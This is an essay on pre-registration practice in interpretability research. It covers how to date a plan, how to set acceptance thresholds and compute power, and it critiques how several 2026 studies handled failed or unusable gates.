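This seems a heavy penalty for a lapse that changed no prompt or analysis. Xu and Chen also acknowledge that they adopted the stricter reading after seeing the results. A plan could avoid the problem by distinguishing deviations that might affect a result from record-keeping lapses.

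### Five ways to date a record

| Method | What it proves | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commit in a private repository | Very little to an outsider, who sees only the order of events that the researcher reports | The researcher, or the hosting company if its logs are released |
| Public repository | The plan existed by the time an outsider copied it or the host logged it | The host, or whoever holds the copy |
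| OSF registration | The registered files existed on the registry's date and have not changed since | The Center for Open Science |
| Signed timestamp (RFC 3161) | A file with this hash existed when an authority signed it | The authority's clock and the security of its signing key |
| OpenTimestamps | A file with this hash existed by the time of a particular Bitcoin block | No single organisation, but the Bitcoin network as a whole |

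The date on a git commit comes from the researcher's computer, and she can set it to any date. Each commit's hash depends on the commit before it, so she can't change an old commit without changing all the later hashes. But she can rebuild the whole history if nobody else has a copy.

Shire and Kim are unusually precise about what their commits support. They call a prediction "registered" if it was committed to their own repository. Of the 88 registered predictions behind claims in their paper, 83 were committed before the recorded run time, 2 were not, and 3 have no recorded run time. Training for those 3 began about a minute after the commit, but the two times come from different machines, and a badly set clock could easily be off by a minute. In two entries of the registry, the prediction, its score and the result all first appear in the same commit, so the history can't show which came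 first.

The code and the registry are public, but the repository with the dated commits is private. The host's push log is available on request and would be better evidence than the commits, because the host's server recorded the times.

Xu and Chen's first three freezes also depend on a private repository for their dates. They give the time of the first as 06:53:11 UTC on 30 September 2026 and print the hash of the plan. Readers can use the hash to confirm that the plan attached to the paper is the file described, but not to confirm when it was frozen. Xu and Chen registered the fourth study with OSF as well, which gives it the best evidence for its date, but it is also the only study whose results all ended up descriptive.

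Lu committed the predictions to a public repository and describes the git timestamp as an immutable mark. Lu argues that a researcher couldn't revise a prediction afterwards without leaving evidence. That is true only if someone else copied the earlier history or the host kept a log of it.

Lu had also written a hook, a small program meant to block a paper from being built or published unless a registration predated the final experiment. On 22 September 2026 Lu found that none of the project's three settings files connected the hook to anything. Lu found no sign that it had ever been connected, but the hook kept no log and two of the settings files had no version history, so Lu doesn't claim that it never ran. Even a working hook would only have compared a git date with a date in a results file, both from Lu's own system. Lu rightly calls the timestamp "a record, not a gate". Like the other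 four methods, it can date a plan but can't stop anyone from running the experiment first.

An OSF registration puts the date in someone else's hands. The registry keeps a read-only copy of what the researcher submits, and she can keep it private for a time under an embargo. Lu and Yan registered the hashes of their study files at four milestones in October 2026:

| Milestone | OSF's time (UTC) | What it came before, by their account |
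|---|---|---|
| M0 | 13 October, 18:54 | Anyone looking at the main average over the added detectors |
| M1 | 14 October, 00:11 | Any pooled statistic from the frozen code |
| M2 | 14 October, 04:14 | Any run of the trained detectors on the structural tests |
| M7 | 16 October, 01:48 | (records the final results) |

OSF's records support the middle column, while the right-hand column depends on Lu and Yan's own logs. They wrote the plan about 18 hours before M0, and some runs had started by then. The evidence for that period is file times and private commits, which are imperfect. The plan's header gives 21:20 but its file timestamp is 20:51, a mismatch they recorded in their first amendment and left uncorrected. They later added eight follow-up studies with written plans but no outside timestamp before the results. They call these "specified in advance" and reserve "pre-registered" for the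 plans they registered externally, a distinction other researchers could usefully copy.

RFC 3161 is an internet standard for signed timestamps. The researcher sends a hash of the plan to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. She gets the signed receipt within seconds and doesn't have to reveal the plan. Anyone can check the signature later, but a dishonest authority, or someone who stole its key, could sign a false time.

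OpenTimestamps removes the need to trust one authority. It combines many people's hashes into a single hash and puts that into a Bitcoin transaction, so forging the date would mean rewriting the blockchain. The drawback is delay, because Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes on average and the transaction may not get into the next one. A block's stated time can also be off by an hour or more.

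Gracia (2026) ran into this delay in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, a study of whether official corrections to laws, internet standards and scientific papers had reached the datasets that developers train on. Gracia timestamped a plan for each step. For four steps the Bitcoin block came before the first results, but for three others it came 5 to 22 minutes after them. Gracia says that for those three, the evidence for the order is the study's own logs. The most likely explanation is that Gracia was impatient to start, and waiting for the block would have avoided the doubt about the order.

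A more serious gap is that the Bitcoin timestamp doesn't cover the search rule behind Gracia's headline figure, as Gracia discloses. The figure is that 1,989 of 2,082 corrected errors in EU law (95.5%) were still present in a legal dataset. The sealed plan for this step was properly timestamped, but its search rule got 24 of 30 cases right and failed its accuracy check. Gracia lengthened the rule after reading the cases and did not seal the new version. The new rule then got 30 of 30 right on a fresh sample, which is good evidence that it works.

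### What no timestamp proves

A timestamp can't show that the researcher hadn't already seen the data. This is a particular risk in interpretability, where the model and the test questions are often public before the study starts. Shire and Kim disclose that they wrote two of their rules for classifying results after the averages to be classified existed.

Xu and Chen documented what they had seen more thoroughly than most. They kept a numbered log of every contact with held-out material and left out 518 questions that an earlier project had used. They meant to log each contact before it happened, but they missed one and added it afterwards. The log makes their account easier to check for consistency, though readers still have to take it on trust. Researchers who can wait for a model's release can give much stronger assurance by registering before the developer releases it.

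A timestamp also can't show that there was only one plan. Suppose the researcher with the truth probe seals two plans, one predicting that the probe will beat the words-only classifier and the other predicting that it won't. She can then reveal whichever turns out to be right, with a genuine date. Hash-only methods make this easy because hashes are quick to produce and keep the plans hidden. A public registry makes it somewhat harder, since registrations normally become visible eventually, but she could still use a second account or a second registry.

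A complete list of attempts helps if readers believe it is complete. Lu keeps an append-only catalogue of every idea tried, with 18 concluded studies, 17 of them negative. So many negative results make it seem unlikely that the record was faked. But Lu maintains the catalogue, and the software that checks new ideas against it reports overlaps but doesn't block them.

Finally, proving a plan's date does not show that the plan is good. Shire and Kim sorted their own predictions after the fact and judged that 17 of the 69 that held were not substantive. Some of these were true by definition, and others only checked that a step had worked as intended. Gracia admits setting some predictions when part of the result was already known, and says registration in that study provides "traceability, not bold predictions".

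Lu's case is more worrying because the prediction could have failed. Lu had registered a prediction that two measurements from separate studies would correlate across a model's layers. It passed with a correlation of 0.52, but the correlation fell to 0.05 when Lu removed the padding from the attention data.

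## How an acceptance threshold turns a measurement into a verdict

The researcher with the truth probe now has a dated plan that names her layer, her data and her primary statistic. She still has to say which values of that statistic would count as success, and her rule should give a verdict for every possible value. She doesn't need a rule for every number she reports. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a set of studies on what neural networks learn about fluids, separates three kinds of pre-registered result. Primary results decide the verdict, secondary results have a rule but don't affect the verdict, and descriptive results have no rule.

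### Rules for passing

The simplest rule accepts a result if the estimate is above a threshold, m. For example, Merin labelled a gain of 6.4 points "UNCLEAR" because it was below the threshold of 8.25. This rule is lenient because when the true effect is exactly m, the estimate is above m half the time, and a smaller effect can pass by chance, especially in a small study.

A stricter rule requires the whole 95% interval to lie above m. The lower end of the interval is the estimate minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error (SE) is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. An effect of exactly m now passes only 2.5% of the time, but the rule also rejects many effects that really do exceed the bar. If the true effect is θ, the chance of passing is

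Φ((θ − m)/SE − 1.96),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Φ(0.84) is 80%, so an effect needs to be about m + 2.8 SE to pass 80% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a pre-registered study of language models that grade text, uses the same factor with m at zero and calls 2.8 SE the minimum detectable effect.

| True effect | Estimate above m | Whole interval above m | Three interval gates |
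|---|---|---|---|
| m − 1 SE | 16% | 0.2% | almost never |
| m | 50% | 2.5% | 0.002% |
| m + 1 SE | 84% | 17% | 0.5% |
| m + 2 SE | 98% | 52% | 14% |
| m + 2.8 SE | 99.7% | 80% | 51% |

The last column assumes that the three gates are independent and that each effect is the same distance above its own bar.

The truth probe scored 71% on 200 held-out statements, with a standard error of about 3.2 points. It passes if its confidence interval is entirely above the words-only score of 64%. A probe with a true accuracy of about 73% would pass 80% of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 71% would pass only about 59% of the time. With 800 held-out statements, the standard error would halve, and a true accuracy of 68.5% would be enough to pass 80% of the time.

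This treats the words-only score as a fixed number, although it is also an estimate from the same 200 statements. A rule that compares an effect with a matched control should use the interval for the difference between them. If the probe and the words-only classifier make unrelated mistakes, the interval for the 7-point difference runs from about −2 to +16, and the probe fails. If the probe correctly classifies every statement that the words-only classifier does, the interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.5, and the probe passes. A control rule can reject effects that the control also produces, but it can't detect artefacts that the control lacks.

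Some claims need to pass several tests at once. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics, where researchers often simplify a system by tracking only a few variables. A common test is whether those variables predict their own future values. A simplification that sets everything to zero passes this test, because a value that is always zero is perfectly predictable. It passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems, and the other five were numerical failures.

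The paper adds a second gate, which checks how well the simplified variables reproduce quantities chosen beforehand. Of 72 empty candidates in constructed systems, 47 passed the first gate and none passed both. All 24 correct simplifications passed both gates when the experimenters supplied the right variables, but only 17 did when the software had to estimate them.

Joining gates with "or" makes a rule looser. The paper also tested a rule that accepted a proposed mapping between two models if either of two scores exceeded 0.5. One of these, CKA, measures how similar two sets of activations are without using the mapping, so randomly rotating the mapping doesn't change the score. The rule accepted 12 of 20 null cases in language models, while the other score alone would have accepted two of them.

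Each added gate lowers the chance that a true claim is accepted. With 80% power at each of three independent gates, the chance of passing all three is 0.8³, or 51%. Raising this to 80% requires about 93% power at each gate, which takes an effect 3.4 standard errors above the bar or roughly 50% more data. Gates that share data are rarely independent. If they tend to pass and fail together, the chance of passing all three with 80% power at each is between 51% and 80%, and a researcher can estimate it by simulating the whole rule before freezing it.

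### Where the bar comes from

The best acceptance threshold is usually the smallest effect that would matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends choosing this number before seeing the data and justifying it on practical, clinical or economic grounds. That is harder in interpretability than in medicine. Often nobody knows how large a difference between activations must be to change anything a user would notice, so a researcher may pick a round number instead.

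The same number, m, can also support a claim that an effect is absent, which a non-significant result can't do by itself. An equivalence test requires the interval to lie entirely between −m and +m. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) combines this with an ordinary test to give a positive, negative or inconclusive verdict. It warns that these labels can hide a lot of uncertainty, since a "positive" result may have a very wide interval.

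*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies how narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly, set a band of ±0.4 standardised units before the run. One interval, from −0.334 to 0.139, fell inside the band, so the paper could claim that any effect was smaller than 0.4. But the 195 measurements came from only 75 prompts, which makes the interval narrower than it should be. The paper gives 0.335 as the smallest detectable effect and says the true figure is materially larger. If only the prompts count as independent, that figure would be about 0.54, and the study could easily miss an effect of 0.4.

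It is risky to choose this kind of threshold after seeing the interval, because some band will always be wide enough to contain it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculated the narrowest band that each of its results would satisfy, but states that these bands only rule out larger effects and don't establish equivalence. The band for a replication on a Mistral model was ±0.427, and the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

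A threshold can also be set from a null or random control, but it may end up below what the control itself would score. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared how vision and language models represent the same 2,047 pictures and captions. For each model they joined the inputs into a tree using the shortest possible links, then counted the links that two models' trees had in common. One of their registered rules required at least 70% of these shared links to join an input to its nearest neighbour. The median was 88% at one depth and 89% at another, which met the threshold. But Shi and colleagues note that links of this kind make up about 84% to 85% of a tree anyway, so a random selection of links would also have passed.

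The same rule had another gate with the opposite problem. It checked whether the overlap in the remaining links grew with model size, which would have suggested that larger models share more than nearest neighbours. The trend at the last layer was 0.57, above the registered threshold of 0.5, but it also had to be significant at p ≤ .0125 after a correction for four tests. Five model sizes have only 120 possible orderings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or .008, and the next is .017. The trend could therefore pass only if the true ordering gave a stronger trend than all 119 others. It didn't, so the rule counted the trend as absent, although failing such a weak test is little evidence about whether a trend exists.

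Pilot data can show how much a measurement varies if the pilot resembles the main experiment. Shi and colleagues also tested whether two training runs of a network produce representations that agree within a tolerance. They set the tolerance from pilot runs on 100,000 images, then trained the main networks on 25,000 and 250,000. With 25,000 images, none of the 96 pairs trained on separate data agreed under any training procedure, so applying the tolerance did not distinguish the procedures.

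In a second experiment, they took the tolerances from pilots of the same size. One verdict still depended on the exact tolerance. At 250,000 images, only a minority of the pairs agreed under the registered tolerance, but 95 of 96 agreed under one that was 7.8% larger. They reported the result as sensitive to the tolerance and made no claim either way.

Earlier results are a convenient source for a threshold, but they let a researcher choose one that she already knows similar data will meet. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) froze its thresholds on 20 July 2026, by its own account, when the values for one of its six model versions were already public. The five new versions are therefore the real test. The paper fixed some further choices five days later, after all the values had been measured, and labels them as weaker than registered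 choices.

Shi and colleagues likewise used earlier pairs of models to set a tolerance for new ones. They predicted that the overlap between two models' lists of nearest neighbours would stay stable if the lists grew in proportion to the data set. The earlier pairs had not followed this pattern when each list held a single neighbour, so the prediction excluded that case. All 15 new pairs fell within the tolerance, but only 5 do if that case is included. The result therefore confirms the prediction, but only for lists of more than one neighbour.

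A threshold set at a published effect size may also be too high. If journals favour large effects, the published figure is probably larger than the true effect, and a faithful replication could fail to reach it.

### A reversed prediction in Gemma 2 2B

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) has a rule that assigns a verdict to every possible position of the interval. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher on one small Google model, Gemma 2 2B. Its repository is public and has an archived release, but the claim that the freeze came before the data depends on the commit history.

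Holonomy is a measure of curvature. An arrow carried around a closed path on a globe, without any turning along the way, comes back pointing in a different direction because the surface is curved. Richards measured this rotation around small loops in the model's activation space and divided it by the area of the loop:

H = |θ|/A.

Here θ is the angle of rotation and A is the area. Each loop lies in a plane defined by two directions. An "active" plane uses two sparse autoencoder features that are active at that point, a "mixed" plane uses one active and one inactive feature, and a "random" plane uses two random directions. Richards predicted higher holonomy on active planes, which would suggest that holonomy is concentrated where the model represents meaning.

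The experiment used 390 base points, each the activation at the last token of a 64-token passage from Wikipedia. Richards measured three kinds of plane at two magnitudes for every point, for a total of 2,340 measurements. The magnitude is how far the activation extends into the plane. Richards rescaled it to shared values so that differences in size wouldn't be mistaken for differences in meaning.

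The primary statistic was the average of log H for active planes minus log H for mixed planes, adjusted for two nuisance measures. The materiality threshold was a 25% increase, or log 1.25 = 0.2231 on this scale. A prediction would be "corroborated" if the whole 95% interval lay above 0.2231, "falsified" if the whole interval lay below it, "inconclusive" if the interval straddled it, and "undefined" if the data didn't allow the comparison.

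| Prediction | Estimate and 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Active planes have more holonomy than mixed planes | −0.294 (−0.440 to −0.149) | Falsified |
| Greater magnitude raises holonomy | −0.094 (−0.227 to 0.039) | Falsified |
| Holonomy rises from random to mixed to active planes | None | Undefined |

A log difference of −0.294 is a ratio of about 0.75, so active planes had roughly a quarter less holonomy than mixed ones. The interval corresponds to a reduction of 14% to 36%.

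Richards calls this a preregistered reversal, but the registered rule only allowed the verdict "falsified". That verdict covers many different results, including the one for the prediction about magnitude, whose interval includes zero. Even an interval from +0.05 to +0.15 would have led to the same verdict, although active planes would then have had more holonomy, as predicted, just not 25% more. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) uses the more exact term "practical non-superiority" for what the rule establishes, which is that the effect is no larger than the threshold.

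There is still good evidence that the sign is reversed, because the whole interval lies below zero. Richards also says that active planes had "materially less" holonomy. To support this by the same standard, the whole interval would have to lie below −0.2231, but its upper end is −0.149. A secondary model does give an interval entirely below that threshold, from −0.424 to −0.235, but a secondary analysis can't change the primary verdict. A fifth verdict for effects beyond the negative threshold would have established in advance when a result counted as "materially less".

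The rule was also stricter than the planned power suggests. Richards chose the sample size for 90% power to detect an effect at the materiality threshold. This must mean power to distinguish such an effect from zero, since an effect of exactly 25% would be "corroborated" only 2.5% of the time. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.074. For an 80% chance of corroboration, the true log difference would have to be 0.2231 + 2.8 × 0.074, or about 0.43, which is 54% more holonomy on active planes.

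The third prediction was undefined because random planes naturally had much lower magnitudes than the others. Rescaling gives a fair comparison only where the natural ranges overlap, and the three kinds of plane did not share a wide enough range. The plan provided for this case by limiting the comparison to active and mixed planes. At the lower magnitude, random planes had more holonomy than mixed ones, contrary to the predicted order, but Richards gives no verdict on this because the comparison relies on extrapolation.

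The verdict doesn't establish what caused the difference. A mixed plane still contains one active feature, so the test did not compare meaningful planes with meaningless ones. The active planes also used the most strongly active pair of features, and activation strength could matter more than meaning. After the freeze, Richards found that one measure of distortion in the loop calculation accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap between active and mixed planes. The instrument may therefore have measured stretching and shearing as well as rotation.

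### Gates on the instrument

Some plans set pass conditions for the measuring code as well as for the result. Shi and colleagues required their code to pass six known-answer checks before they analysed any real data. For each check, they built synthetic pairs of representations with a known relationship and compared the code's output with the correct answer.

The code passed four of the six checks. It narrowly failed one because a fitted curve explained 0.9978 of the variance and the plan required 0.999. The more serious failure was in a program that estimated the overlap between two models' nearest neighbours, which was wrong by up to 0.057, nearly three times the tolerance of 0.02.

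Shi and colleagues amended both checks. The curve then passed an easier test, which scored it on the data used to fit it. They didn't rebuild the synthetic data as the amendment specified. They also broke the plan's order by running one comparison on real data before recording the amendment, though that comparison used neither of the failed checks.

The researchers had planned to use the overlap program to test whether their theory could predict overlap in larger data sets. They never ran that test because none of the replacement programs they considered passed a preliminary check. To pass, a program had to beat two simple baseline predictors on synthetic data. In three of the four comparisons, however, the baseline was exactly or approximately the process that had generated the data, so a program had little or no room to improve on it. The failure is therefore not evidence against the theory.

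Acceptance tests for an instrument should also include a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist. Shi and colleagues used a rule to classify pairs of models by whether their overlap rises, stays flat or falls as the data set grows. They found no rising pairs. But the rule had labelled all nine synthetic examples of the rising type as flat, so they treat that part of their theory as untested.

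They could also have learned from simulation that another of their gates was likely to block a verdict. That gate required two rival predictions to differ by at least 0.113 before the data could decide between them, and the actual gap was 0.092. Their simulations, frozen with the plan, had returned "uninformative" in 84% to 88% of runs at similar levels of overlap. The gate prevented a weak conclusion, but a different design might have given them a better chance of reaching a verdict.

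### Null controls for autoencoder features

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines whether rejecting null examples is enough to make a test trustworthy. Its interpretability experiments include sparse autoencoders trained on four layers from two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Each feature's assigned concept is the next token that is most over-represented when the feature is active. A feature passes the enrichment test if that token appears at more than four times its usual rate.

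The test rejected all 16 null examples, which included random directions, scrambled features and features that were almost never active. None scored above 1.2, so the acceptance threshold of four seems high enough to exclude nulls. But most of these nulls were easy to reject, and the paper says that the set "tests little". Even the noisy copies of real features scored only 1.0 to 1.2, while the originals scored 137 to 187.

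The next question was whether an enriched feature affects the model's predictions of its concept. The experiment subtracted the feature's contribution from the model's activations and measured the increase in prediction error, ΔL, where the concept occurred (C) and elsewhere (¬C). It then calculated

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C) / SE,

where SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature counted as supported if S exceeded 1.96 and predictions of the concept got worse. Each enriched feature had three controls from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had a different top concept.

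The experiment took the 150 most enriched features from each layer. Of these 600, 191 had concepts that occurred too rarely in the test data and 4 had no suitable control, which left 405.

| Model and layer | Features | Enriched features supported | Controls supported | Positive controls detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | 79% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
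| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | 7% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | 55% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% | |

The difference between enriched features and controls was 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 29 to 58, so enrichment is informative. But it is not a reliable guide to what a feature does, even though every null hypothesis was rejected, because more than half of the features that passed the enrichment test had no support from ablation.

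The ablation test may have missed the effects of some unsupported features. To check this, the experiment removed directions that should influence the concept by construction. In Pythia-410M, removing them often had the wrong effect, so these positive controls can't validate the test. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the positive controls, and it supported 40% of enriched features and no matched controls. Low sensitivity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the shortfall in Pythia-160M, although the paper chose which layers to rely on using the same score that measures detection.

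A second intervention, which switched features on where they are normally inactive, gave somewhat better results. It supported 65% of the features, and 70% had support from at least one of the two interventions. But the second intervention had no matched controls, so some of the extra support may come from disturbing the model in general.

These figures are not the ones that the frozen specification first produced. By the paper's account, a commit on 1 September 2026 fixed the main outcome, the difference between enriched features and controls, and a rule to withdraw the claim if its interval included zero. The first run supported 46% of enriched features and 7% of controls, a difference of 39 points. The experimenters then made seven changes, all after seeing that result:

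- They split the data three ways, so that they chose concepts on one part and tested them on another.
- They defined a concept by the next token instead of the token where the feature was active.
- They removed only the feature's own contribution instead of everything along its direction.
- They calculated the standard error over sequences instead of individual tokens.
- They used three controls per feature instead of one, also matched them on strength of activation, and decided by majority.
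- They stopped resampling sequences when calculating the final interval.
- They left out features whose concepts were too rare to test, as the specification had required.

Most of these changes seem to be improvements, and some made the test harder to pass. The share of enriched features with support barely changed, but the share of controls with support fell from 7% to 0.5%. Part of that fall comes from the majority rule. With only the first control, the share is 2%, and the difference between enriched features and controls is 43 points. Excluding the rare concepts affects the headline figure more. Counting those features as unsupported would lower the share of enriched features with support from 45% to 31%. Of the 191 excluded features, 118 had the same concept, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article.

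Both runs also departed from the specification by using the 1.96 cut-off to define support, where it called for a bootstrap interval that excluded zero.

The difference was positive in all four layers in both runs, which is fairly strong evidence that enriched features do better than controls. The 45% figure is weaker evidence, because the experimenters chose the procedure that produced it after seeing the first result. Running the revised procedure on other models, with the specification frozen again, would show whether the figure holds.

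## What happens when a frozen threshold fails or proves unusable

If the researcher with the truth probe freezes her rule, runs her script and misses the threshold, one possible explanation is that the model doesn't represent truth, but there are others.

| Why the claim did not pass | What it might look like | What she may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis failed a sound test | The probe only ties with the words-only classifier, on enough statements to detect a real advantage | This probe, at this layer, lacks the advantage she predicted |
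| The instrument failed its check | The same files give 71% on Monday and 58% on Tuesday | Her measurement is unreliable and the hypothesis is still untested |
| The threshold was uninformative | She required 99% accuracy, but 5% of her labels are wrong | Very little from the verdict, though the score may be useful |
| She did not follow the plan | She averaged over all the tokens instead of reading the last one | It depends on the change and on what she had seen when she made it |

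A failure can have more than one of these causes, and the researcher may have to investigate to find out which. That investigation is post hoc and easy to bias, because after a disappointing result she is likely to look for faults that she would have overlooked after a good one.

### Three failed gates

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, ran a study in stages, with a gate at each stage. The model was a small transformer that answers questions about cause and effect in invented worlds. In some of these worlds, X and Y rise together even though raising X would lower Y. The model tends to follow the misleading correlation, although Xun had previously decoded the causal structure from its activations with a linear probe. In the new study, Xun tested whether an intervention could make the model use that structure.

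All three gates in the first stage failed:

| Question | Registered criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the test measure an effect on the model's behaviour? | In at least 25 of 50 worlds | 11 worlds |
| Are the activations similar for the two kinds of evidence? | Similarity (CKA) of at least 0.7 | 0.061 to 0.068 |
| Does a detector of misleading worlds work on unfamiliar ones? | AUC above a floor | 0.366 in the worst case |

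The first failure mainly showed that the test didn't work in most worlds. This was an instrument failure, so it leaves open whether behavior-coupled readout exists, though Xun reads it as showing that it "does not exist". A world counted as measurable only if removing the evidence changed the model's answers by a minimum amount, and 39 worlds fell short. In the other 11, interventions at the best sites restored about 80% of the change on average.

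The second threshold was probably too strict, since even comparisons within a single family of worlds averaged only 0.431. But a result below 0.07 would have failed any reasonable threshold. The third result is the clearest failure of a hypothesis, because the detector had an AUC of 0.962 on familiar worlds but did worse than guessing on one unfamiliar family.

Xun had decided in advance what to do after each failure, and went on to test interventions directly. In the next stage, Xun copied activations into the model from a matching case in which the model behaved as desired. This restored 89% of the change at the best site, which passed the plan's 50% threshold. Only 48 of the 608 worlds Xun screened were eligible for this test.

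### Conclusions written before the results

For the later stages, Xun also wrote the sentence the paper would print for each outcome and hashed it with the criteria. The evidence that this came before the data is Xun's own log.

One of these stages tested a complete pipeline, in which a detector determined when the software added a direction to the model's activations. The pipeline failed three of the five criteria. The frozen sentence read "behavior-level release is not achieved at this resolution with this method".

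That was accurate, but it didn't explain why. The detailed records showed that the detector never fired in 2,400 attempts on the worlds that needed the intervention, so the model ran unaltered every time and the intervention was not tested. Xun had first logged the failure as the intervention disturbing the model without any benefit, then corrected the entry after checking the records.

Before collecting new data, Xun then registered an amendment that removed the detector and applied the intervention to every prompt. To pass, the intervention had to reduce the model's constant bias towards the misleading answer to 0.08 or less. The bias fell from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength. This was much closer to a sound test of the hypothesis, because the intervention actually ran, and at a site where copying activations had worked.

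The evidence doesn't support the frozen sentence for this outcome, however, which is that the whole family of linear interventions at this site is inadequate. Xun describes the effect as reaching a plateau, but the bias was still falling at the highest strength Xun tried. The experiment doesn't show whether more strength would have helped. It might not have, because the intervention also made the model less sensitive to the true causal effect. Xun also judged the copied activations by a different measure, so their success doesn't show that a bias of 0.08 was achievable.

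Writing the conclusion in advance makes it harder to play down a failure, but a researcher can't anticipate every reason a threshold might fail. She should therefore keep the frozen conclusion narrow and add any explanation separately, labelled post hoc.

A narrow miss still counts as a failure under a frozen rule. In *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026), a study of communication between AI agents, the main measure reached 1.280 against a registered threshold of 1.300. The researchers reported a failure and did not move the threshold or look for a subset of the data that passed. A miss that small is weak evidence that the effect is absent, so readers need the estimate as well as the pass-or-fail result.

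### Observers that gave different answers to the same question

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set out to test whether one language model could predict from part of another model's solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They never ran this test because their observer models failed the reliability gates that came first.

In the first campaign, the observer scored four candidate solutions to a problem twice in the same session. The plan required a median correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, but the result was 0.400. In the second campaign, the observer ranked ten candidates. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests, then sent the same 100 again at least 24 hours later. The plan required 99% of the full rankings to match, but only 78% did.

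Other metrics would have made the second result look much better:

| Measure of agreement between the same 100 pairs of rankings | Result |
|---|---|
| Same full ranking (the registered metric) | 78 of 100 |
| Same top candidate | 95 of 100 |
| Same order within each pair of candidates | 4,436 of 4,500, or 0.986 |

If two neighbours in a ranking of ten candidates swap places, the full ranking no longer matches, but only one of its 45 pairs has changed. Half of the 22 rankings that changed differed by a single such swap. If Zhu and Zhang had chosen the metric afterwards, they could have called the observer nearly stable. Their plan ruled that out, and they report the other two figures only to show how much the choice of metric matters. Even 0.986 would have missed the threshold of 0.99, so they would also have had to change the threshold to claim a pass.

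Full agreement may still not have been the best metric. Zhu and Zhang recommend choosing a metric that matches the claim it will support. For example, a study that uses only the top candidate should require agreement only on that candidate.

Both thresholds, which Zhu and Zhang had set without a pilot, also turned out to be unreachable. In about 84% of the tasks in the first campaign, the four candidates were either all right or all wrong, which left the observer with little to rank. The smallest gap between two candidates' scores was typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while a score typically changed by 0.007 from one attempt to the next. When Zhu and Zhang simulated averaging up to 500 answers for each score, the gate still failed in every run, so collecting more data wouldn't have solved this.

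The second gate was no more realistic. In follow-up tests with models from four providers, typical agreement on full rankings within a single day ranged from 74% to 88%. Waiting until the next day made almost no difference.

Zhu and Zhang conclude that a gate frozen on an unmeasured quantity tests nothing. That fairly describes the verdicts, which were almost certain to be failures, but the measurements are still informative. They show anyone who needs a full ranking of ten candidates from this observer that roughly one in five will change when they repeat the request. It is still unknown whether an observer can predict the outcome of a partial solution.

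They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's requests would have exposed both problems. They now recommend simulating a gate before freezing it, and using it only if a healthy instrument would pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%.

### A correlation in the wrong direction

A failure is harder to judge when researchers blame the metric for a result that contradicts their theory. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied feature absorption in sparse autoencoders. Ideally, an autoencoder has separate features for "apple", "banana" and "pear", but it may represent them all with a single direction for fruit.

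Their theory predicts when this should happen. Suppose k members of a family are active at once, each member differs from the shared direction by an amount α, and the autoencoder pays a penalty λ for every feature it uses. Separate features reconstruct the activation perfectly, at a cost of λk. A single shared feature costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The total costs are equal when λk = λ + α²k, which gives a critical penalty of

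λ_c = α²k/(k − 1).

Above the penalty λ_c, absorption gives a lower loss, so λ_c and absorption should be negatively correlated across families. The registered rule counted a correlation of −0.6 or lower as a pass, anything above −0.3 as falsified, and values in between as partial. Across 50 word families in the small model Pythia-160m, the correlation was +0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.62.

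Zhang and colleagues accept that the registered test failed. They call the result a "metric-mediated non-transfer", meaning that the theory did not carry over to a real model under this metric but might under a better one.

There are good reasons to distrust the metric. It measured absorption as the share of a family's words that had the same most active feature. In a family of K words, a given feature would be the most active about 1/K of the time by chance, so small families tend to score higher. Zhang and colleagues also put the family size K in the formula instead of the number of active members k, and K/(K − 1) is larger for small families. Both quantities therefore tend to be higher for smaller families, which raises the correlation. Each prompt also seems to have included only one member of a family, and the theory gives no critical penalty when k is 1.

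When Zhang and colleagues corrected the metric by subtracting the 1/K baseline, the correlations fell to near zero. This removed the apparent evidence for an effect opposite to the predicted one, but did not support the prediction.

Their other checks gave little support to the theory either. A prediction about the width of the autoencoder also failed, even though it doesn't depend on family size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this points towards a genuine failure of the theory to transfer. They also registered a replication before measuring a larger model, Pythia-410m. The correlation there was +0.49, and it was +0.12 in a matching test on the original model. They write that adjusting for family size eliminated the spurious signal, but also that it changed these correlations by at most 0.05, which would leave most of the +0.49 in place. The one encouraging sign was a correlation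 of −0.32 between absorption and α² in the larger model.

"Non-transfer" is a fair description, but "metric-mediated" is too strong. The flawed metric probably explains why the main correlation was positive, but it doesn't explain why the predicted effect was still missing after the correction. It would be clearer to report that the registered prediction failed, that the metric was a poor test of the theory, and that correcting the metric produced no support for the theory.

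Zhang and colleagues then developed a replacement statistic, which compares how well the autoencoder's directions match a whole family with how well they match its individual members. They chose a version for each of two layers, froze both, and tested them on families they hadn't used before.

| Layer | Correlation in the families used to choose the statistic | Correlation in new families |
|---|---|---|
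| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 |

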